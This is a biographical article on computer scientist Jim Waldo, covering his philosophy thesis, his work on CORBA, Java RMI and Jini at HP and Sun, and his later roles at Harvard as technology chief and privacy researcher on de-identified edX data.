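# Jim Waldo: a career from Sun Microsystems to Harvard

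## How did a philosopher become a distributed-systems engineer?

Jim Waldo is an American computer scientist who spent about three decades as a software engineer before turning to teaching. Harvard lists him as Gordon McKay Professor of the Practice of Computer Science (a title for people whose standing comes mainly from professional work), chief technology officer of its engineering school, and professor of technology policy at the Kennedy School. Much of his engineering work concerned distributed systems, which are programs whose parts run on several machines and work together over a network.

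None of Waldo's degrees is in computing. At the University of Utah he earned a BS in philosophy in 1973, an MA in linguistics in 1975 and an MA in philosophy in 1976. He finished a PhD in philosophy at the University of Massachusetts at Amherst in 1980 under Terence Parsons, a philosopher of language and logic.

### A thesis on sentences that are neither true nor false

Most of the thesis, *Truth-Value Gaps in Natural Language* (1980), deals with sentences such as "The theory of relativity is shiny." The sentence is grammatical and every word has a meaning. But a theory is not the sort of thing that can shine or fail to shine, so calling the sentence false seems nearly as odd as calling it true. Philosophers call this a category mistake, and linguists call the sentence sortally incorrect. If it is neither true nor false, it has a truth-value gap, which conflicts with the textbook logic in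 which every sentence is one or the other.

Waldo first argued that the oddity must belong to semantics, the part of a grammar that deals with meaning, because neither syntax alone nor Paul Grice's unspoken rules of conversation could account for it. He then compared three existing accounts: a two-valued one by Bergmann, a four-valued one by Martin, and one by Thomason that allowed truth-value gaps. He found that all three mishandled words such as "every" and "some". He also thought the disagreements among them were too fundamental for examples to settle, and preferred Thomason's approach because it was simpler and more general.

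His own system starts from partial functions, which return an answer for some inputs and nothing for others, so "shiny" can yield true or false for a coin and no value for a theory. He restricted "every" and "some" to things of a given sort, and he used a technique called supervaluation to keep the laws of ordinary logic. For example, neither half of "The theory of relativity is shiny or it is not shiny" has a value, but the whole sentence counts as true because it would be true whether the theory were shiny or not. In the fourth chapter, Waldo applied this system to statements about fictional characters, and he claimed that it both simplified and enriched Parsons's theory of nonexistent objects.

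Many programming languages similarly sort values into types, and their compilers reject an attempt to take, say, the square root of a person's name. Waldo discussed the comparison with Sommers and Venners (2001) in *Jim Waldo on Distributed Computing*, two decades after his thesis. He said that formal semantics could handle only trivial pieces of natural language, whereas engineers understood how types combine. His group at Sun had therefore built on types, which it knew were inadequate but well specified.

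### Into industry, and an apprenticeship at Apollo

After his doctorate, Waldo held an academic post at Hampshire College for a year, then joined a startup as a programmer. He worked at two small firms, VI Corp and Pixel Computer, before joining Apollo Computer, an early maker of workstations (powerful desktop computers for engineers and scientists).

Waldo's 2006 essay *On System Design* explains how a philosopher could get into the software industry, though not why he left philosophy. The industry was growing so fast, and computer science was such a new academic field, that employers had far more jobs than candidates with computing degrees. His group at Apollo included a physicist with a doctorate, an engineer with graduate work in psychology, another with a background in anthropology, two musicians and one person with no degree. Only two had studied computer science. In 2006, Waldo very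 much doubted that any of the others could have got a first job as a software engineer if they had been starting then.

Waldo borrowed the philosopher Gilbert Ryle's distinction between knowing *that* something is the case and knowing *how* to do something. He thought analytic philosophy consists almost entirely of knowing how to analyse concepts, build logical models and construct arguments. Very little of its subject matter helped him as an engineer, but he found these techniques just as relevant in computing. He was looking back after more than twenty years, and such accounts tend to make a career seem more orderly than it was. But his early writing on programming supports his account, as the argument about C++ below shows.

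Accounts differ on when Waldo joined Apollo. *Contributors to This Issue*, the author notes in a 1991 issue of *Computing Systems*, gives 1984; others give 1985. According to Harvard's biography, he spent eight years at Apollo and its successor before joining Sun Microsystems in 1992, which favours 1984.

Apollo hired Waldo for a job with no obvious connection to networks. His group built the windowing system and the tools that users saw on the screen, and he was assigned to design and write the library of text components. Each member wrote a series of specifications, from a quick sketch (the "straw man") to a detailed account of every operation (the "iron man"). Once a month the group met away from the office, usually in the manager's apartment, and spent a morning critiquing one specification. The group's architect said little, and his harshest criticism was "That's too hard", meaning that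 the writer had not yet understood the problem well enough to find its simple core.

Waldo later called this his apprenticeship, though he said the architect may never have thought of it that way. He asked other designers he admired, "who did you do your design apprenticeship with?", and every one of them could name somebody. He acknowledged that this was not a scientific survey.

Waldo also got his start in distributed systems at Apollo, according to the Belfer Center, a research centre at the Kennedy School. Hewlett-Packard (HP) bought the company in 1989 and Waldo stayed on. By 1991 he was a consulting engineer in HP's Cooperative Object Computing Division.

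### How a program asks another machine for a file

Suppose a program on a desktop computer needs a file stored on a second computer, the server. The program and the server's software form a small distributed system. Every running program has its own address space, the memory it can reach directly, and location 5,000 in one address space is unrelated to location 5,000 in another. The desktop program therefore cannot read the server's memory directly and has to request the file by sending a message.

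Somebody must decide how that message is formatted, how two kinds of hardware will represent the same number, and how the answer gets back. A critical history of CORBA in ACM Queue describes this as a nightmare in the early 1990s. Programmers who wanted to connect different kinds of machine either wrote all the communication code themselves or left the machines unconnected.

A remote procedure call (RPC) handles much of this work by making the request look like an ordinary function call. The programmer writes something like `read_file("report.txt")`, as though the function were part of the same program. This line actually calls a stub, stand-in code that packs the function's name and the file's name into a message and sends it to the server. Matching code on the server unpacks the message, runs the real function, and sends back the contents of the file. The stub unpacks the reply and returns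 the contents to the calling program, which has been waiting much as it would for any other function to finish.

Object-oriented programmers would organise the same task around the file, which they would make an object. An object is a unit of software that holds data and that other code can use only through a fixed set of operations, which for a file might be `open`, `read` and `close`. The object's interface is the list of those operations, with what each accepts, returns and can report as an error. Engineers can rewrite everything behind the interface without having to change the programs that use it.

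### The object request broker and the first CORBA standard

An object request broker combines the two ideas. It carries a call from one object to another, wherever the second one runs.

Before either program runs, a developer describes the file object's interface in a language made for the purpose, and a compiler turns the description into a stub for the calling program and matching code for the server. The calling program holds a reference to the file object. This reference is an identifier, not a location in memory. When the program calls `read` on the stub, the stub packs up the request and gives it to the broker. The broker uses the reference to find the object, and starts the server's program if it is not already running. On the server, a component called an object adapter passes the request to the matching code, which calls `read` on the real file object. The result returns by the same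 route.

The gain over a plain RPC is that the caller has to know less. Under the *Common Object Request Broker Architecture* (CORBA), a 1991 standard from the Object Management Group (OMG), a client doesn't need to know where an object is, how it works inside, or what it takes to reach and activate it. OMG is an industry consortium that publishes specifications and leaves its members to write the software.

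According to his Harvard biography, Waldo led the design and development of the "first" object request broker while at HP and was instrumental in getting the technology into the first CORBA specification. The Belfer Center repeats the claim in the same words, so it is not independent support. Trade press reports from 1991 are a better check, but they discuss companies and do not mention Waldo.

In the spring of that year Tech Monitor, a technology news service, described two competing designs. HP and Sun had jointly submitted their Distributed Object Management Facility, and the computer maker NCR and the database firm Object Design had just joined them. Developers using this system described objects in a Class Definition Language. The rival bid came from Digital Equipment Corporation (DEC) and a young company, HyperDesk, whose design used a programming interface, a set of functions for a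 program to call. Tech Monitor's *Objections overruled* explained in June that HP and Sun each had their own RPC system, HP's inherited from Apollo, and that customers were holding back until one of them won. A broker above both systems could make that choice matter less, which gave the two companies a practical reason to work together.

The HP and Sun design nearly won the vote that month. Independent software vendors objected, and OMG gave the two camps 90 more days to merge their work, which its president, Chris Stone, later called "ninety days of tyranny". The agreed specification included both the static method from HP's side, in which developers define the objects when they set up the broker, and the dynamic method from DEC and HyperDesk, which lets objects join while the system is running. Tech Monitor reported that HyperDesk and DEC altered their programming interface to fit the language-based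 approach. HP's team revised its Class Definition Language, which became CORBA's Interface Definition Language. OMG dates version 1.0 to August 1991 on its specification page, but to October in its *History of CORBA*.

The second half of the biography's claim looks sound, at least for the team, because a central piece of the standard came from HP and its partners, and HP's spokesman in the June report came from Waldo's division. The claim to have been first is harder to defend. IBM also had a broker by mid-1991 but had joined OMG too late to submit it. Tech Monitor's *Object Management Group reveals the results of the Distributed Object collaboration* records that when the companies presented the merged design, DEC claimed its product was the first on the market to implement it. HP and Sun were promising theirs for the second half of 1992. HP may still have had the earliest working design.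 OMG's list of contributors dates HP's copyright from 1989 and those of the other original submitters from 1991, which fits an early start but is weak evidence that HP had a working broker by then.

ACM Queue calls the first version of the standard a false start. It supported only C, and brokers from different vendors could not work together until OMG standardised a common protocol in a later version.

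### The argument over C++

Waldo was an early user of C++, an object-oriented extension of C. His publication list on dblp includes a 1987 workshop paper on building a hypertext toolkit with C++. In 1991 he joined a dispute over one of the language's newer features.

In C++, programmers define objects by writing classes, and a new class can inherit from an existing one, called its base class. At first a class could have only one base class, but Release 2.0 added multiple inheritance, which lets a class have several. Cargill (1991) objected that nobody had published a convincing example of a problem that needed multiple inheritance, and wanted the committee standardising C++ to see such examples before accepting the feature.

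In *The Case For Multiple Inheritance in C++*, Waldo (1991) answered Cargill as a philosopher would. He numbered Cargill's premises and supplied the unstated ones. Having "misspent [his] youth as a logician", he remarked that the resulting argument came close to a textbook fallacy, the appeal to ignorance. He also rejected the idea that a language should drop any complicated feature it can do without. He pointed out that beginners struggle with C's `for` loop and that a `while` loop can do everything it does, yet nobody proposed abolishing it.

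He then gave the example of a program with three kinds of employee records: temporary ones that vanish when the program ends, persistent ones saved to disk, and remote ones held in another address space. One function prints the name of any employee. Another forces any persistent object, whether an employee or an item of stock, to save itself. A persistent employee must work with both functions, so its class needs two base classes. A programmer could get a similar effect with single inheritance by attaching a helper object that points back to the employee, but the functions would then handle two separate objects, while Waldo's claim was about a single object that works with both.

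Waldo thought such examples were rare because textbooks concentrated on implementation inheritance, where a new class reuses the code of an old one. His own example depended on inheriting either an interface with no code behind it or a layout of data, and the benefit of this appears only in large systems. Sakkinen (1992), who had his own criticisms of the C++ rules, found the example convincing enough for one form of multiple inheritance. Waldo later edited *The Evolution of C++: Language Design in the Marketplace of Ideas*, a collection that MIT Press published in 1993.

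The remote employees in that article work like a small broker. Each is a surrogate, a local stand-in that turns every operation into an RPC to the real object. Waldo wrote that its purpose was to "cloak the difference between local and remote objects", but he warned that programmers would sometimes need to know which kind they had. He moved to Sun in 1992, and two years later he and three colleagues there published "A Note on Distributed Computing", which criticised systems such as CORBA for trying to hide that difference.

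## What did he argue and build at Sun Microsystems?

Waldo stayed at Sun, a maker of workstations and servers, until 2010. In *A Note on Distributed Computing* (1994), Waldo, Geoff Wyant, Ann Wollrath and Sam Kendall argued that programmers must treat an object on another machine differently from one in their own program's address space.

### The vision of unified objects

The paper argued against the view that local and remote objects are the same kind of thing, so that a programmer can write the same code to call either. It gave CORBA as the most recent example and also named three research systems, Arjuna, Emerald and Clouds.

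On this view, developers first write an application without considering where its objects will run. They then move objects between machines to improve its speed. Finally, they test how it handles crashed machines and broken links, and add protection where needed. Moving an object should never make a correct program incorrect, because its location is a detail that the interface hides.

"A Note on Distributed Computing" acknowledged the attractions of treating local and remote objects alike, such as being able to repair or replace one object at a time. But Waldo and his co-authors had seen similar promises before. Designers had made network communication resemble messages in the 1970s, procedure calls in the 1980s and objects in the 1990s, following the programming fashion of the time. Each time, according to the paper, the proportion of applications that were distributed hardly rose, though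 it gave no figures. It argued that this was because getting data on and off the network had never been the hard part.

### Four differences between local and remote calls

The most obvious difference between local and remote calls is latency, the time between making a call and getting its result. In 1994 a remote call took 10,000 to 100,000 times as long as a local one. If a program makes 1,000 local calls to an object and each takes a tenth of a microsecond, they take a ten-thousandth of a second in total. If the object is on another machine, the same calls take between one and ten seconds.

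Supporters of unified objects answered that hardware would become fast enough, as it had for other techniques that once seemed wasteful, and that new tools would show which objects communicated most, so developers could place them together. Waldo and his co-authors doubted that the speed gap between local and remote calls would narrow, but accepted that nobody could rule this out in advance.

Memory access is the second difference. A pointer, which records a location in memory, is meaningless in another address space. A system could hide this by controlling all access to memory, or by making programmers use object references instead of pointers. The authors thought this was possible too, though programmers would have to learn a new style. They worried more about systems that were supposed to hide the difference but still allowed pointers, because programmers who trusted them would eventually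 send a pointer to a machine where it was useless.

They thought that partial failure was different in kind. When a local function fails, either the whole program fails too or the operating system can detect what happened. In a distributed system, one machine or link can fail while everything else continues, and no central authority can tell the remaining machines which part failed. A caller that gets no reply cannot tell whether the machine is dead or the link is broken, or whether the operation took place before the failure. Faster hardware does not help, and software between the caller and the network cannot supply information it does not have. They concluded that hiding this difference did not "even seem to be logically possible".

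They made a similar argument about concurrency, where several calls reach an object at once, but gave it only two paragraphs. This case is weaker because a program on one machine can also run several threads (sequences of instructions that run side by side). Waldo and his co-authors replied that the programmer can control the order of calls in such a program when necessary, with help from a single operating system, but nobody controls the order in which calls arrive from separate machines.

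Designers who still want a single model for all objects therefore face a dilemma. They can write every interface as if the object were local, but then the program can't handle partial failures and breaks when they occur. Or they can write every interface as if the object were remote, in which case even an object that never leaves its program must include code to handle lost messages and uncertain results. This second option makes local programming as hard as distributed programming, although the single model was meant to simplify distributed programming.

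### Why a better queue does not help

Waldo and his colleagues expected the objection that reliability may be a matter of "quality of service", so that a developer who wants a more robust system can keep the same interfaces and put better components behind them. They answered it with the example of a queue.

One application puts work requests into a queue, and another takes them out and does the work. The first keeps crashing because its calls to the queue time out, so its programmer makes it retry each call until it succeeds. The crashes stop, but now some jobs are done two, three or four times.

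A time-out can mean that the request never reached the queue, or that it arrived and the reply was lost. In the second case, the job is already in the queue and retrying adds it again. The queue cannot just delete duplicates, because two identical entries may be separate jobs. Giving every request an ID would let the queue recognise a repeat, but the interface has no place for an ID. Because the interface is standard, neither the programmer nor the vendor can add one, so the vendor cannot fix the fault by building a better queue.

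The standard could have included request IDs from the start, as a supporter of unified objects might reply. This would work, but designers would still have to think about failure when they write the interface, which is the paper's main point. Requiring request IDs for every queue, even those inside a single program, would lead to the second half of the dilemma.

Waldo and his co-authors drew practical evidence from one of Sun's own products, the Network File System (NFS), which let programs use files on a server through the same operations as files on a local disk. Sun left those operations unchanged, although they had been designed for conditions in which errors were rare and usually catastrophic. Administrators therefore had two poor options for handling a server that stopped responding. With a soft mount, the program received an error, and programs that did not expect one could easily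 corrupt their files. With a hard mount, the almost universal choice by 1994, the program froze until the server came back, so one crash could stop many workstations, including some with no apparent connection to that server.

"A Note on Distributed Computing" also called NFS arguably the most successful distributed application yet, which complicates the paper's case. Users had evidently found the convenience worth the occasional freeze. The paper answered that NFS worked only for fairly small groups of machines in one place, with an administrator on hand to sort out failures, and that larger systems would not have this protection.

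"A Note on Distributed Computing" supported keeping interface definition languages and brokers. It proposed that developers declare whether each class of objects was for local or remote use, and that compilers generate different code for the two. If an object needed both kinds of access, developers should split it in two, perhaps with a shared implementation. The paper also allowed a middle category for objects in separate address spaces on one machine, where a single operating system can keep track of failures.

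### Objections from Emerald, and a later convert

Black (2000), one of the designers of Emerald, thought the paper had misdescribed the language. In *Distributed Objects*, a message to a programming mailing list, he agreed that failure was the core problem of distributed systems but said Emerald had never tried to hide it. Local and remote calls had the same syntax and meaning, but special operations revealed where an object was, and a programmer could attach a failure handler to any call.

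Emerald's designers also had a practical reason for wanting one kind of object. In *The Development of the Emerald Programming Language*, Black, Hutchinson and colleagues (2007) recalled that an earlier system, Eden, had separate local and remote objects. Programmers had to decide in advance which they needed, and often wrote the same thing twice, such as a local queue and a distributed one. This is a drawback of the separation that Waldo and his co-authors recommended.

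Black's objection shows that the dilemma was too stark, because a language can use one form of call and still let programmers see locations and failures. The objection doesn't solve the queue problem, though. A failure handler can report that a call went wrong, but the caller still needs a request ID to retry safely.

The developers of Akka, a toolkit for building programs from small units that exchange messages, accepted the argument but drew a conclusion that Waldo and his colleagues had rejected. On their documentation page *Location Transparency*, they cite the 1994 paper as a "classic" and agree that starting from local calls and extending them to the network is bound to fail. Akka instead treats all communication as remote, even within one machine, and then optimises the local case. Its developers evidently thought the extra burden on local programming worth accepting.

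A 1997 reprint of the paper carries a dedication to Wyant's memory and a two-page afterword by Waldo, Wollrath and Kendall (1997).

### Java RMI

By then Waldo and Wollrath had a chance to apply their own advice. *A Distributed Object Model for the Java System* (Wollrath, Riggs and Waldo, 1996) described Remote Method Invocation (RMI), which lets a Java object call an object in another address space. RMI became part of Java with version 1.1 in early 1997. CORBA had to work with many programming languages, so it needed an object model independent of any one language. RMI was designed for Java at both ends, so it could follow Java's rules wherever they made sense.

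The paper's example is a bank account with three operations, `deposit`, `withdraw` and `balance`. To make the account available to other machines, its programmer writes a remote interface that extends the interface `Remote`. Each operation must declare that it can raise a `RemoteException`, Java's signal that communication failed during the call. The compiler requires code that uses the account to handle this exception or explicitly pass it on. The client uses the account through a stub that has the same remote interface. If the client lacks the stub's code, RMI can download it while the program is running.

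If `deposit` raises the exception, the client knows that something failed but has little or no idea whether the money reached the account. Repeating the call might deposit the money twice, just as retrying duplicated the jobs in the queue. Wollrath and colleagues acknowledged this flaw in their example. They advised designers to consider operations that are safe to repeat, and noted that transactions, which make a group of changes take effect together or not at all, would solve the bank's problem.

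RMI also changes how arguments are passed. In ordinary Java, a method receives a reference to the caller's object, so any later change to the object affects both the method and the caller. In a remote call, RMI copies ordinary objects and passes remote objects by reference. Suppose a client asks the bank for an account and sends an ordinary object containing the name "Robin Smith". If the client then corrects the spelling to "Robyn", the bank's copy still contains "Robin". If the client sends a remote object instead, the bank receives a stub that forwards calls to the original.

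Comparing the contents of two remote objects would require a network call, which might fail, but Java's standard `equals` method has no way to report a `RemoteException`. The designers therefore made `equals` for remote objects check only whether two references lead to the same object.

Cook, Tilevich and colleagues (2009), in *Language Design for Distributed Objects*, found the 1994 argument persuasive but thought that RMI hid the network in exactly the way that argument had condemned. A remote call looks just like a local one, and a programmer can satisfy the compiler with an exception handler that does nothing. Each call also still makes its own trip across the network. Cook and colleagues were promoting their own alternative, which sends a block of operations to the server in one trip.

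RMI's critics are right about latency, since nothing in the line `acct.balance()` suggests that it may run thousands of times slower than the lines around it. They are less convincing on partial failure, because RMI includes the possibility of failure in the interface, as the earlier paper recommended. Even a programmer who ignores the failure has to write an empty handler for it.

RMI is also the clearest evidence of Waldo's part in Java. dblp lists a companion paper by Roger Riggs, Waldo, Wollrath and Krishna Bharat on "pickling", which turns an object into a stream of data for transmission. These papers document work on Java's networking and object transmission, not the design of the language itself, whose specification James Gosling, Bill Joy and Guy Steele wrote. In 2010 Waldo published a book about the language, *Java: The Good Parts*.

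### Jini

Waldo was the lead architect of Jini, which Sun announced in July 1998. Jini extended RMI to networks whose members join and leave. In an interview with Sommers and Venners, he credited a team that included Wollrath, Ken Arnold and Bob Scheifler, and praised their manager, Mark Hodapp.

In *The Jini Architecture for Network-Centric Computing* (1999), Waldo explained how a printer could join a network without anyone configuring it. When somebody plugs it in, the printer broadcasts a request for a lookup service, a directory where services register, in a step called discovery. The lookup service replies with a proxy, a Java object for communicating with it. The printer then registers by storing its own proxy in the directory.

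To print, a computer finds the lookup service in the same way and requests an object with a particular Java printing interface, not one named "printer". The lookup service sends it the printer's proxy. The computer downloads any code the proxy needs and calls the proxy's operations. A colour printer would also match, because its type includes all the operations of the basic printer type.

The proxy comes from the printer, so the two can communicate in any format the manufacturer chooses. If the manufacturer changes the format, it supplies a new proxy and the computer needs no update. Waldo considered this the main difference from CORBA, where the communication code belongs to the client and a new protocol requires changes at both ends.

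Jini uses leases to handle devices that leave the network. The lookup service registers the printer for a limited period, and the printer must keep renewing the lease to stay listed. If the printer is unplugged, crashes or loses its network link, the renewals stop and the lookup service drops the entry when the lease runs out. The lookup service does not have to work out which of these occurred, so a lease is a practical response to partial failure. The response is incomplete, because a computer can still receive the proxy of a printer that is no longer available until the lease expires. Jini also included interfaces for transactions, the remedy that the RMI paper had suggested for its bank account.

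In 1999 Waldo wrote that users could rely on Java's built-in security against the risks of code downloaded from strangers. But in November 2001 he told Sommers and Venners that securing a system that downloads code was his team's biggest task.

### Why Jini did not spread

Sun launched Jini in 1999 with great publicity. About three years later, Franc Romano, Sun's marketing manager for Jini, admitted to Datamation that it had not lived up to the early hype. He estimated that as many as 80,000 developers were working with it, but said it was still far from mainstream.

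Romano and others blamed the decision to present Jini as a technology for devices. Danh Le Ngoc, whose company made Java processors, said that Jini built on RMI was too big for small embedded devices. Laura Koetzle, an analyst at Forrester Research, made a similar point about the Java virtual machine, the software that runs Java programs. Waldo's design let a small device delegate this work to another machine, but only if a suitable one was on the network. Jini also competed with web services and JXTA, another Sun project, which did not require Java. Aidan Humphreys, who had built a Jini product, suspected that Jini conflicted with Sun's more successful Java software for businesses.

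Waldo had already argued in the 2001 interview that Jini was about services, and that a device was only one way to provide them. He said that "Jini is not about devices any more than Java is about applets", the small programs that ran in web pages.

In October 2005 Waldo was still defending the idea of moving code between machines. He told a group of Java developers in New York that a network protocol is almost impossible to remove once people depend on it, and that moving code was the only way out (Joyce, 2005, *The Edge is Everywhere*). Joyce thought Jini had been ahead of its time, and noted that the travel site Orbitz was using it to help keep its servers running.

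The complaints about devices cannot fully explain why Jini never became mainstream, because Sun had already shifted its focus to software services by the time of the Datamation article. Jini's dependence on Java probably mattered more. A proxy hides the protocol from a client, but the client must be able to run the proxy, whereas programs in any language can use a shared protocol. Sun released Jini under an open-source licence in 2005 and handed it to the Apache Software Foundation in 2007. Apache renamed it River and retired the project in 2022 for lack of activity.

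Waldo's later work at Sun included Project Darkstar, a server system for online games. Latency and concurrency were again central problems, because the server had to respond quickly to many players who might be changing the same virtual world at once. He discussed the field in a 2008 article, "Scaling in Games & Virtual Worlds". He left Sun in 2010.

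## How did he come to Harvard, and what did he do there as technology chief and privacy researcher?

Waldo began teaching at Harvard while he was still an engineer at Sun, and he gradually moved to the university. In a 2012 post on his Harvard blog, *End of the year ramblings…*, he wrote that a course on distributed computing first brought him there. The DevNexus conference introduced him during his Sun years as an adjunct faculty member who taught that subject, while O'Reilly, a technical publisher, listed him as a professor of the practice. Neither biography is dated, but O'Reilly's is probably later because it lists Project Darkstar, his last project at Sun, as his current work.

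The year he started at Harvard is uncertain. The Org, a website of organisation charts, gives January 1996. But it lists the same date for both his professorship and his post as chief technology officer, which he took up in 2011, so the date is weak evidence for either.

By 2011 he held his present title, Gordon McKay Professor of the Practice of Computer Science. Gordon McKay was a nineteenth-century manufacturer of shoemaking machinery who left Harvard a bequest for applied science. Many Harvard engineering professors in different fields have his name in their titles.

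Waldo also worked at VMware, whose software lets one physical computer behave like several. He was a senior staff engineer there, according to the Harvard Gazette's *SEAS Professor of the Practice Jim Waldo named University CTO*. He designed clouds (pools of computers that customers use over a network), according to the Berkman Klein Center, Harvard's centre for research on the internet and society. He was probably at VMware only briefly, since he left Sun in 2010 and started his new Harvard post on 6 June 2011.

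### The first chief technology officer

Harvard made Waldo responsible for the architecture and implementation of the technology behind its research, teaching and administration, and for leading the creation of technical standards. Nobody had held the job before, and Waldo (2011) admitted in *Trying out the blog…* to "making things up as I go along". He worked within Harvard University Information Technology (HUIT), the central organisation that Anne Margulies ran as chief information officer.

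In his first months he proposed a rule for deciding when Harvard should write its own software, in a blog post archived with *Back to Normal, or Something Like It*. Software is expensive to build and even more expensive to maintain, and Harvard does not sell any, so it should buy a product if a major vendor offers one. Because few vendors serve universities, the next choice was an open-source package, even one that did only half of what Harvard needed, since Harvard could alter it. If nothing suitable existed, Harvard should write the software as an open-source project and invite others to help maintain it. Waldo acknowledged that the other developers might leave and Harvard would then have to maintain the code alone.

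He also described himself as a "technology canary", there to warn HUIT about changes before they arrived. In *My Life as a Technology Canary* (2011), he gave the example of a calculator for estimating the cost of a Harvard education, which the financial aid office had put on Amazon's servers. In one month it received about 300,000 hits, and Amazon charged 63 cents. Waldo noted that the site did little computation and held no confidential data, but he thought that even at a hundred times the price, renting would be cheaper than running Harvard's own servers.

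By April 2015 HUIT had committed to moving 75% of its services to the cloud within three years. Waldo (2015), in *Architecture at HUIT*, explained that the organisation had traditionally chosen machines and software separately for each application. This had made sense when engineers needed to get the most out of every machine, but the complexity now outweighed any gain in speed. He set up a small Architecture Decision Group to agree on common designs. The group met in private, published its decisions and reasons on a public wiki, and invited engineers to object.

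Waldo argued for the cloud and helped set the technical rules, but his colleague Jason Snyder was responsible for creating the migration plan and carrying it out. Snyder also took on the management of Waldo's office, according to an undated HUIT announcement, *IAM Program Director Takes on Expanded Role*. The migration eventually covered hundreds of applications, according to Harvard University's *HUIT Cloud Project*.

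Students had complaints about more immediate problems. In *Students and Technology*, a 2012 letter to the student newspaper, Margulies agreed that many of HUIT's online tools were "clunky and inadequate" and asked students who had built better ones to contact Waldo. At the end of that year, Waldo wrote that between two-thirds and three-quarters of the IT budget had historically gone to administrative computing. He predicted that the proportions would reverse, with most of the money supporting teaching and research.

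Looking back after about six years, Waldo listed projects he had helped to oversee: a new course management system, a new student information system, a rebuilt system for logins and access, and the transfer of most email to the cloud. By his own account, some had disappointed people, but Harvard had not had to abandon or rewrite any of them.

### When he moved to the engineering school

Waldo still held the university post in April 2015, when he listed the chief technology officer among the members of his new group. His Berkman Klein Center biography also gives him that title, and it calls the engineering school by the name it adopted in June 2015. In 2021, EdScoop's *Harvard hires search firm to replace retiring longtime CIO Anne Margulies* identified him as the engineering school's chief technology officer, so he changed posts between mid-2015 and 2021.

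Snyder later held the university post and left it in January 2023 for a job in the Massachusetts state government (Hamid and Schisgall, 2023, *Harvard Chief Technology Officer to Step Down for Healey Administration Post*). Wikipedia still gives Waldo the university title, but HUIT's *CIO Council* listed him in 2026 as chief technology officer of the engineering school.

### From a national study to student records

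Waldo began working on privacy before he joined Harvard's administration. According to the Belfer Center, while at Sun he co-chaired a privacy study for the National Academies, which advise the US government on science and technology. He edited the resulting report, *Engaging Privacy and Information Technology in a Digital Age* (2007), with Herbert Lin and Lynette Millett. The *Journal of Privacy and Confidentiality* published the report's executive summary and first chapter in 2010, according to dblp.

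At Harvard he also taught a course on privacy. Waldo (2014), in *Anonymity, Privacy, and Big Data*, recalled choosing the topic partly because he thought events were unlikely to overtake it. He was wrong, and privacy became one of his main research areas.

His best-documented study came out of edX, the non-profit online course platform that Harvard and MIT launched in May 2012. Waldo had spent much of his time on the launch. The platform recorded what students did, and both universities had promised to treat the data as a public good. On 30 May 2014, a team that included Waldo released records from 16 courses, which other researchers downloaded more than 650 times in the first month.

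The team could not publish its data as it was, because the Family Educational Rights and Privacy Act (FERPA), the US law on student records, allows a university to release them freely only after de-identification, which means altering the data so that nobody can link records to particular people. Deleting names is not enough. Latanya Sweeney, a computer scientist who taught the privacy course with Waldo, had shown that ZIP code, date of birth and gender together single out 87% of Americans. Details like these, which can identify someone when combined but not on their own, are called quasi-identifiers.

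### How k-anonymity works

Sweeney's remedy was k-anonymity. A data set is k-anonymous if every record has the same quasi-identifiers as at least k − 1 others, so that anyone looking for a particular person finds a group of at least k. Two methods can make a data set k-anonymous. Generalising replaces exact values with broader ones, and suppressing deletes values or whole records.

In this invented example, the quasi-identifiers are country and year of birth, and k is 2.

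| Student | Original record | After generalising | After suppressing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | France, 1980, grade 10% | Europe, 1980, grade 10% | France, 1980, grade 10% |
| 2 | France, 1980, grade 30% | Europe, 1980, grade 30% | France, 1980, grade 30% |
| 3 | France, 1981, grade 70% | Europe, 1981, grade 70% | deleted |
| 4 | Latvia, 1981, grade 90% | Europe, 1981, grade 90% | deleted |

Students 1 and 2 already match, but 3 and 4 are each unique. Generalising keeps all four students and the correct average grade of 50%, but nobody can then compare France with Latvia. Suppressing students 3 and 4 preserves the countries, but the average falls to 20% because those two had the best grades. Even with the generalised version, anyone who knows that a Latvian born in 1981 took the course can work out that this student scored at least 70%.

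For the edX data, the team set k at 5, following guidance from the US Department of Education. The quasi-identifiers it chose were course, country, gender, age, level of education and number of forum posts. It included forum posts because a determined person could have collected them from the course website and matched the totals to the records.

### What de-identification did to the results

The team then repeated its original analysis on two de-identified versions of the data, one that relied more on generalising and one, the version it had released, that relied more on suppressing. Daries, Reich, Waldo and colleagues (2014), in *Privacy, Anonymity, and Big Data in the Social Sciences*, reported these differences:

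| Measure | Original | More generalising | More suppressing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Course registrations | 841,687 | 18% fewer | 24% fewer |
| Registrations that led to a certificate | 5.1% | 2.9% | 2.8% |
| Women | 29% | 26% | 26% |
| Holders of a bachelor's degree or higher | 63% | 63% | 63% |
| Median actions recorded for the more active students | 3,645 | 2,194 | 2,052 |
| Correlation between grade and forum posts | 0.146 | 0.064 | 0.156 |

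The drop in certificates matters most, because critics of online courses often pointed to how few students finished them. By these figures, more than half of the roughly 43,000 certificates in the original data disappeared. Only 8% of students posted in a forum, and they tended to be active in other ways too. An unusual number of posts made a record easy to recognise, so the procedure tended to delete the most active students. Small courses also tended to lose a larger share of their records, because each student had fewer others to blend in with. One MIT course lost about half its records, while Harvard's huge introductory computing course, which had no forum data, lost about 5%.

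Reich (2014), a co-author, summed up the result in an opinion piece with the same title, arguing that researchers can have anonymous data or open science, but not both. This goes further than the evidence, which came from two methods applied to one data set. The paper argued more carefully that nobody can predict which future analyses de-identification will spoil, so any new finding from the public data might be an artifact of the procedure.

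Daries and colleagues traced the problem to the law's assumption that privacy, which hides facts about a known person, is the same as anonymity, which hides the person behind known facts. They discussed two other ways to protect students. One was differential privacy, which keeps the records in a secure database and limits the questions researchers can ask it so that the answers do not expose anyone. Daries and colleagues called this promising but still an open research problem.

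The authors thought new rules were more feasible in the short term. Researchers would get data in which they might be able to recognise people, but would have to accept legal and ethical limits on its use. "We must eventually have trust in researchers", they wrote. They conceded that enforcement would be difficult, and it would be even harder if anyone could download the data.

### A more hopeful second study

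A year later, in *How to De-Identify Your Data*, Angiuli, Blitzstein and Waldo (2015) investigated the cause of the distortion. They suspected that averages shift when rare quasi-identifiers are correlated with high grades, as in the invented table above. To test this, they raised k, which forces more deletions, and found that the average grade became more distorted. Removing the quasi-identifiers whose rarity was most closely tied to grades reduced the distortion, and artificially strengthening that tie increased it.

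This suggested grouping values more broadly and removing fewer records. The researchers sorted the values of each quasi-identifier into bins with a minimum number of records, using narrow bins for common values and wide ones for rare values. They then compared how many students in each course had only registered, looked at some of the material, explored most of it or earned a certificate. The approach that favoured suppression skewed these results by as much as 20%. With at least 5,000 records in every bin, the largest error was under three percentage points and most were within one.

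Broader bins blurred the correlations between forum posts and measures such as grades. Bins of 3,000 kept those correlations close to the original but reproduced participation less accurately. Angiuli and colleagues found no setting that was best for everything, but they were still "more confident than we were a year ago" that researchers could share de-identified data without ruining it.

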